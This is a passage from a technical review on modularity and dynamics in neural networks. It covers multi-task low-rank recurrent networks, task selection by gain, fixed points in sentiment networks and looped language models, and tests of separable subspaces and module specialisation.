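Marschall and colleagues then made one task strong enough to dominate any other single task and kept adding weaker ones. Activity in the strong task's subspace declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. After the drop, the network was in what they call the spontaneous state, in which no task dominated and the units' activity fluctuated irregularly.

The small overlaps between subspaces were negligible with two tasks, but they matter here. Each of the other tasks leaks a little into a given subspace, and hundreds of these leaks add up to noise. The rhythm becomes a weak, noisy oscillation, and the memory drifts slowly along the line where its two stable states used to be.

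In the reviews published with *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, one reviewer asks whether the drop simply marks the limit on how many tasks the network can store. Each rank-two task uses four lists of weights, so the lists can all be linearly independent only if there is at most one task for every four units, and the drop comes at about that ratio. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the theory a stronger task still works when more other tasks are stored, which a fixed limit would not allow.

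The other reviewer objects that the paper calls the fluctuations chaotic without showing that they are. Irregular activity alone doesn't establish chaos; one would also have to show, for example, that tiny differences between two states grow over time. The reviewer also points out that the network's activity becomes irregular partly because D stays fixed as tasks are added, which makes the weights larger overall. Networks with strong random weights are known to become irregular in this way. Scaling all the weights down would prevent this but would also weaken every task.

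### Selecting a task by its connections

The network can still perform one task at a time if something raises that task's strength. In the simplest version of the theory, a task takes over when its strength D exceeds 1/(G · a). If the gain G in the spontaneous state is 0.5 and a is 0.8, the threshold is 2.5. A task with a strength of 2 stays in the background, but raising its strength to 2.6 selects it.

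Just above the threshold, single units still fluctuate, but the task's latent variables change smoothly because the fluctuations average out over the population. A further increase in D suppresses the fluctuations in single units too.

The required change is small compared with the network's weights as a whole. Suppose a network stores 1,000 equally strong tasks and must increase the strength of one by half. The overall magnitude of the weights grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so the change is 0.5/√1,000, or about 1.6% of that magnitude. One reviewer considers the small size of the change the most useful part of the result, since a large enough boost would be expected to select a task.

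In another simulation, the network switched among 150 tasks, spending 80 time constants on each. Its activity stayed within a few dimensions during any one task but spread over many more across the whole run.

This network would probably show a clean double dissociation if an experimenter selected one task at a time and removed one subspace at a time. Tasks that cannot run at the same time could therefore score high on Saha and colleagues' test.

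How a brain would change one low-rank piece is less clear. Marschall and colleagues suggest neuromodulation or rapid changes in synapses, but a reviewer notes that these usually scale everything a neuron sends or receives, which affects all the tasks. They also suggest that the latent variables could themselves be neurons, perhaps in the thalamus, which would avoid this problem. Then n would describe the connections to those neurons and m the connections back, and changing the neurons' gain would change D. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes a similar trainable network, in which one subnetwork scales the low-rank pieces of another's weights.

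### Why an input fails here but works in trained networks

In trained networks, a constant rule input selects the task. Marschall and colleagues also tried to select a task this way, by adding a constant input along one of the task's own m directions, but even a strong input did not select it.

The rate formula suggests why. The input pushes units away from zero, where their slope is highest, so it lowers the gain for every task, including the one it is supposed to help. The input does not change D or a.

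A different input could work, even in untrained weights, if it flattened some units and not others. In a rank-one network each unit contributes D m_i n_i to the task's feedback, multiplied by its own slope. Suppose that four units, all with a slope of 1, contribute as follows:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Task B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

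Task B has the stronger feedback and wins. If a constant input holds units 3 and 4 on the flat part of their curves, their contributions drop to zero. Without any change in the weights, the totals become 1.7 for task A and 0.7 for task B, so task A wins and task B can no longer sustain itself.

Marschall and colleagues did not test inputs of this kind, so one reviewer considers their test too narrow. In trained networks, gradient descent can find whatever input directions work, such as the rule inputs that silence different groups of units in Yang and colleagues' network. The negative result therefore applies to one type of input and doesn't show that inputs can't select tasks. Marschall and colleagues suggest that rule inputs in trained networks may work by changing the gain, perhaps in task-specific populations.

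### When a computation needs distinct populations

In this literature, a population is a group of units whose weights follow the same statistical pattern. The hand-built network has one population and therefore one gain. With several populations, an input could raise the gain of one and lower the gain of another.

Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues studied what population structure adds in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics* (2022). Ostojic, a co-author of that study, and Fusi review this line of work in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023). They conclude that a network making context-dependent decisions, such as judging either motion or colour, needs distinct populations in its connections but not necessarily in its activity.

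A network of four units is enough to show the difference. The two stimuli are A and B, and each unit passes on its summed input unless the context silences it.

| Unit | Active in | Responds to | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context A | A + B | ½ |
| 2 | Context A | A − B | ½ |
| 3 | Context B | A + B | ½ |
| 4 | Context B | A − B | −½ |

In context A the output is ½(A + B) + ½(A − B) = A, and in context B it is ½(A + B) − ½(A − B) = B. Both pairs respond to the same mixtures of stimuli, so sorting units by their stimulus preferences would not separate them. The pairs differ in how their input weights relate to their output weights and in which context activates them. Task variance could still reveal the groups here, because each pair is inactive in one of the contexts.

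Whether the populations also differ in their stimulus preferences depends on training. In the feedforward networks that Ostojic and Fusi discuss, training barely changes the random input weights if the initial output weights are large, so the units keep their mixed responses. If the initial output weights are small, training also changes the input weights, and the units become selective. Unit clusters may therefore partly reflect the size of the initial weights, whereas the populations defined by their connections reflect what the task requires.

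*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* gives a general version of the rule, in which the rank sets the number of latent variables and the number of populations limits what the network can compute with them. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* applies this rule in an untrained, hand-built network of 30,000 units. One third of the units receive the stimuli. The context signal selects the computation by modulating the other two thirds, which pass information on to the decision.

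It is less certain that several populations are necessary. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) reported that rank-two networks can perform context-dependent integration, and *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) describes that work as dealing with single populations. Whether a network needs several populations probably depends on what it has to compute and how flexibly.

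### What the model leaves out

eLife published the work in September 2026 as a reviewed preprint that had not yet been revised. Its editors called the study valuable and the evidence solid. Besides the objections above, one reviewer doubts that the results extend easily to tasks with stimuli and responses, as the paper suggests. The theory describes how the network behaves once it has settled, but changing inputs may keep it from settling, and a trial may end before one task has suppressed another. The other reviewer notes that the theory of the selected state is less "analytical" than the paper implies, since most of it requires numerical solution and only a special case is tractable.

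The model's most important simplification for the question of modules is that no two tasks share a component. Marschall and colleagues assumed this to keep the mathematics manageable and left reuse to future work. The model therefore can't explain why trained networks use one ring for several tasks, but it suggests that sharing could reduce interference. Interference grows with the number of separate pieces the weights must store, and a network that builds fifteen tasks from a few shared motifs has fewer pieces to store than one that stores each task separately.

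## Evidence from networks trained on text and images

Most of the evidence so far comes from fairly small networks and tasks that researchers built from a few requirements. Networks trained on ordinary text and images are harder to study because nobody knows beforehand which parts they should contain. Researchers have looked for fixed points in some of these networks and for separable subspaces in others, but they have rarely combined the two approaches.

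### A running score for reviews

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) published an early application of fixed-point analysis to natural data, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained networks to read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative, using four architectures, one ordinary and three gated, and three collections of reviews.

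The input changes with every word, so no task period has a constant input. The researchers therefore searched for fixed points with the input set to zero, which is very close to the average input over all words. They found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network.

Their main example is an LSTM, a gated network, trained on Yelp reviews. Its fixed points lie along a single curve that lines up with the readout weights. Words such as "great" push the state towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. The network keeps a running score, much as Mante and colleagues' network adds up evidence along a line. Near a fixed point, a word x has a lasting effect of about

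r (ℓᵀ J_in x)

Here J_in is the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the input, ℓ is the selection vector, as in Mante and colleagues' network, and r points along the curve. The number in brackets is how much the word contributes.

The slowest direction has a time constant of about 1,000 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so this direction still keeps about 84% of the first word's effect at the end of the review. The next two directions have time constants of about 100 words and keep only about 17% of that effect.

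The researchers tested the linear approximation by using it to predict the next state after each word. The typical error was about 10% of the size of the state. This is a lenient measure, because if the state moves only a little with each word, predicting no movement would also give a small error. When they ran whole reviews through the linear version, its errors accumulated, and it classified the reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the lower accuracy comes from the approximation rather than from linearity itself.

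The task also needs little more than a running score. A simple classifier that ignores word order was 93.4% accurate on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, and on the IMDB film reviews it beat all four kinds of network. Adding up scores for single words can't account for phrases such as "not bad", and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the gated networks have another mechanism for handling them.

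The line appeared in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset. This is good evidence that a familiar motif can arise from training on natural text, but it is little evidence about modules, since each network learned only one task and nobody tried to disrupt the line.

### Why the search doesn't fit a standard transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers:

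x(k+1) = x(k) + f_k( x(k) )

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) points out that each layer has its own weights, which is why f has a subscript, and that the stack runs for a small, fixed number of steps, between 6 and about 100. Because no single update repeats, the concept of a fixed point doesn't apply to the stack. A state that one layer leaves unchanged will usually be changed by the next.

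Text generation repeats an update, because the model appends each new token to the text and runs again. But the state is the whole text, which keeps growing and so never returns to an earlier value. A model stuck repeating a phrase comes closest to an attractor, but only if the state is taken to be just the last few tokens.

If the layers repeat, a pair of layers can have a fixed point even though the state moves at every layer. Suppose that layer 1 turns x into x/2 + 1 and layer 2 turns x into x/2 + 3. Layer 1 alone has a fixed point at 2, and layer 2 alone has one at 6. A state that starts at 2 stays there after layer 1 and moves to 4 after layer 2, where a standard transformer would stop. If the two layers run repeatedly, the state settles into a cycle, with a value of about 4.67 before layer 1 and 3.33 before layer 2.

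### Language models that repeat their layers

Looped language models apply the same block of layers several times to each token, which gives them more computation without more weights. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on 256 math word problems and measured how far the state after each loop was from the state after 128 loops. In three models (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to loop), the state converged quickly, and each layer reached its own fixed point, as in the two-layer example. In the fourth, Ouro, the state kept drifting.

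Few tokens failed to reach a fixed point in the models that converged. In Huginn, about 0.02% failed. With a long system prompt the figure rose to 0.14%, and most of these tokens followed an orbit instead. The researchers chose the classification thresholds by looking at plots, and they warn that the exact percentages depend on that choice.

Ouro receives the prompt only at the start, whereas the other three models receive it again at every loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight models and counted a token as settled if the last steps of its state were less than a quarter as large as the first. In the three models that receive the prompt at every loop, 98–100% of tokens settled, compared with only 10–19% in the smaller Ouro model, which has 1.4 billion weights.

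The larger Ouro model, with 2.6 billion weights, reached 93–96%. Blayney and colleagues saw drift instead, but they tested the smaller model, and the criterion here is much looser. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for only six loops, and a state whose steps have shrunk to a quarter may still be some way from a fixed point. Another model, LoopUS, settled without receiving the prompt again, but it has a built-in gate that smooths the state.

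*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on performance instead of distances. When a looped model processes a token, each loop normally uses stored results from the same loop for earlier tokens. If those earlier tokens have reached fixed points, the results of their final loop should work just as well. This substitution barely changed Huginn's accuracy on the word problems, but Ouro's fell sharply. It also reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2% in a 1.6-billion-weight model that the researchers had trained with the same number of loops throughout.

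The fixed points depend heavily on the models' design. Blayney and colleagues also examined 12-layer models with random, untrained weights. With the input supplied at every loop, most ways of normalising the state gave stable fixed points, but no version was stable without it. Fixed points in a looped model are therefore weak evidence of learning, as are groups of correlated units that exist before training.

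The training procedure also affects how well a model handles extra loops. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% when the training signal had passed back through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had passed through only the last two. Developers disagree on whether looped models should have fixed points. Some keep the number of loops small and do without them, while *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that keep iterating until the state has almost stopped changing.

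### Fixed points that aren't memories

These fixed points serve a different function from the ring in MemoryPro or the line in the review networks. For three language models converted to loop, Blayney and colleagues examined the part of the update that carries the state linearly from one loop to the next, and found that its largest eigenvalue magnitude was between 0.45 and 0.52. At 0.5, less than 0.4% of a displacement remains after eight loops. This calculation leaves out attention and the other nonlinear parts, but it suggests that the starting state soon has little effect.

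They can do this because the prompt is always present as input. The fixed point is the model's response to that input, so it resembles the stimulus-period fixed points in MemoryPro more than the memory ring.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why the repeated input is useful. If a smooth looped network receives its input only at the start, then under a mild assumption, for almost all choices of weights, none of its fixed points has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The fixed points are then isolated and don't form lines or rings, so the input can only affect which of several end states, already determined by the weights, the network ends in. If the network receives the input again at every loop, the end state can vary smoothly with the input. In experiments, small looped transformers without the repeated input scored 0% on a task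 about running sums of bits, with test sequences 16 times as long as the training ones.

The proof doesn't rule out the memories in the multi-task networks, because it concerns exact fixed points and those memories need only slow ones.

These studies don't address whether two tasks share a fixed point in a looped language model. Input interpolation between the internal representations of two prompts would suit a model that receives the prompt at every loop, because the prompt acts as a constant input.

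Blayney and colleagues report one kind of reuse. Each layer's attention pattern, which determines the tokens the layer draws information from, is most similar to its own pattern in other loops. But the design makes this almost unavoidable, because every loop uses the same weights and, as the researchers prove, attention must stabilise once the state does.

### Subspaces for content and style, grammar and meaning

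Saha and colleagues looked for separable subspaces in standard image and language models, using the three kinds of map they had applied to recurrent networks. They divided the activity near the end of each model into two blocks and a remainder.

For images, the blocks were meant to hold content (what a picture shows) and style (how someone painted it). The researchers rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 painting styles. They trained the map to give similar values in the content block for the same scene in two styles, and similar values in the style block for two scenes in the same style. They then tested it on 100 new photographs in 100 new styles.

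The test uses the 99 nearest neighbours of each picture in each block. The style ratio compares how often neighbours in the style block share the picture's style with how often neighbours in the content block do. The content ratio does the same for content, with the blocks swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

Each sentence in the language experiment had a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning, and a grammatical counterpart, which keeps the grammar but changes the words. On new sentences, each block had to pick out the one paraphrase among 70 grammatical counterparts, and the one grammatical counterpart among 70 paraphrases. The grammar score is the grammar block's relative advantage over the meaning block at finding grammatical counterparts. If the grammar block succeeds 80% of the time and the meaning block 5%, the score is (80 − 5)/80, or 0.94. The meaning score works the same way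 for paraphrases.

The table gives the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer, and Pythia 410M, a small language model. The scores count only the nearest neighbour.

| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio | Grammar score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered units | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Reordering the units barely separated content from style, but the linear map separated them clearly. In Pythia 410M, reordering separated grammar from meaning a little, and rotating the activity achieved most of the remaining separation. In GPT-2 XL, a larger language model, reordering gave scores of zero, and the linear map gave 0.95 and 0.79. Most of the image models showed the same progression, but the ResNet family did not. In ResNet-50, both ratios were only 1.17 even with the linear map. Style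 retrieval was poor in every ResNet block, which could mean that these models have discarded most information about style by the final layer, or that they encode it in a form no linear map can isolate.

Two controls make it unlikely that the separation is an artifact of the map. When the researchers shuffled the content and style labels before training, the ratios stayed close to 1. The method also failed to separate the content of digit pictures from the digit's category. This was expected because the content determines the category.

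In the language result, the meaning block may partly match vocabulary, because paraphrases often share words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge. The grammar block could also partly match shared words. The researchers report that sentences with the same grammar rarely have the same word in the same position, but in their published examples, such sentences do share small words such as "through", "their" and "when".

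### Retrieval compared with ablation

The image and language results are weaker than the recurrent-network results because they come from retrieval instead of ablation. They show that one can read two kinds of information separately from a model's activity, but not that the model uses them separately, or uses them at all. In Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, a direction could closely track motion or colour even though the network didn't need it.

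Training also rewarded something very close to what the test measured. The content block learned to place different renderings of a scene close together, and the retrieval test measured whether it did so for new scenes. The recurrent networks were instead tested by ablation, which their training objective did not include.

Saha and colleagues propose the missing experiment, which is to remove the content block and test whether the model loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures. The earlier example of the direction for function words shows that similar experiments are possible on language models.

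The researchers also compared the blocks with brain scans. The style block was better at predicting activity in early visual areas, and the content block was better for higher areas associated with recognising objects. This is further evidence that the blocks carry different information, but it doesn't show what the model does with that information either.

Content and style are also kinds of information rather than computations, so even a successful ablation would show a somewhat different kind of module from the dynamical motifs in the fifteen-task network.

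### Separate functions, separate weights and separate parts

Finding a subspace also doesn't show whether a network reuses its weights. Using weight masks, Csordás and colleagues found that a network used largely different weights for two identical additions. A language model with an "addition" subspace might likewise have several adders that all write their results to it. To find out, one would have to remove the weights needed for one kind of sum and check whether the model can still do the others.

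Inferring separate functions from separate parts is just as risky as the reverse. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman built networks from two recurrent modules, with dense connections inside each module and sparse ones between them. Each module received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if their sum was odd and the second if it was even. For the digits 3 and 8, for example, the answer is 3. A second target was the other digit, to keep the task balanced. Each module only has to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

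If a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exists, the network's structural modularity is

Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The modularity measure Q runs from 0, when everything is connected, to 0.5, when the modules are isolated. The researchers measured specialisation by training a new readout to identify each digit from one module's output, by silencing a module, and by checking how strongly a module's state depended on each digit. By all three measures, the modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, a level that usually counts as very modular. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum.

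The formula helps explain this. Q reaches 0.4 when p is about 0.11. With 25 units in each module, about 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction then remain, far more than are needed to transmit one bit. Modules that look well separated when measured by Q can still share most of their information.

Other conditions mattered as much as the wiring. Modules specialised more when they had few units, when each had its own input, and when their output passed through a narrow bottleneck. They specialised less when the two digits were strongly correlated, because one digit then reveals much about the other. They also specialised less when each module had its own output and the more confident output was used as the answer, since one module often produced most of the answers and so needed information about both digits. Here, as in Turner and Barak's networks, separate channels failed to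 produce separate functions.

Specialisation also changed within a trial. With a constant picture and many connections, it dropped once, right after the modules first exchanged signals. With noisy pictures, it kept falling because each time step brought useful new information to pass on. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules began to specialise in the visible digit, and the second module switched to its own digit only when that digit appeared. Lesioning or reading out the same module a few time steps later could therefore give a different result.
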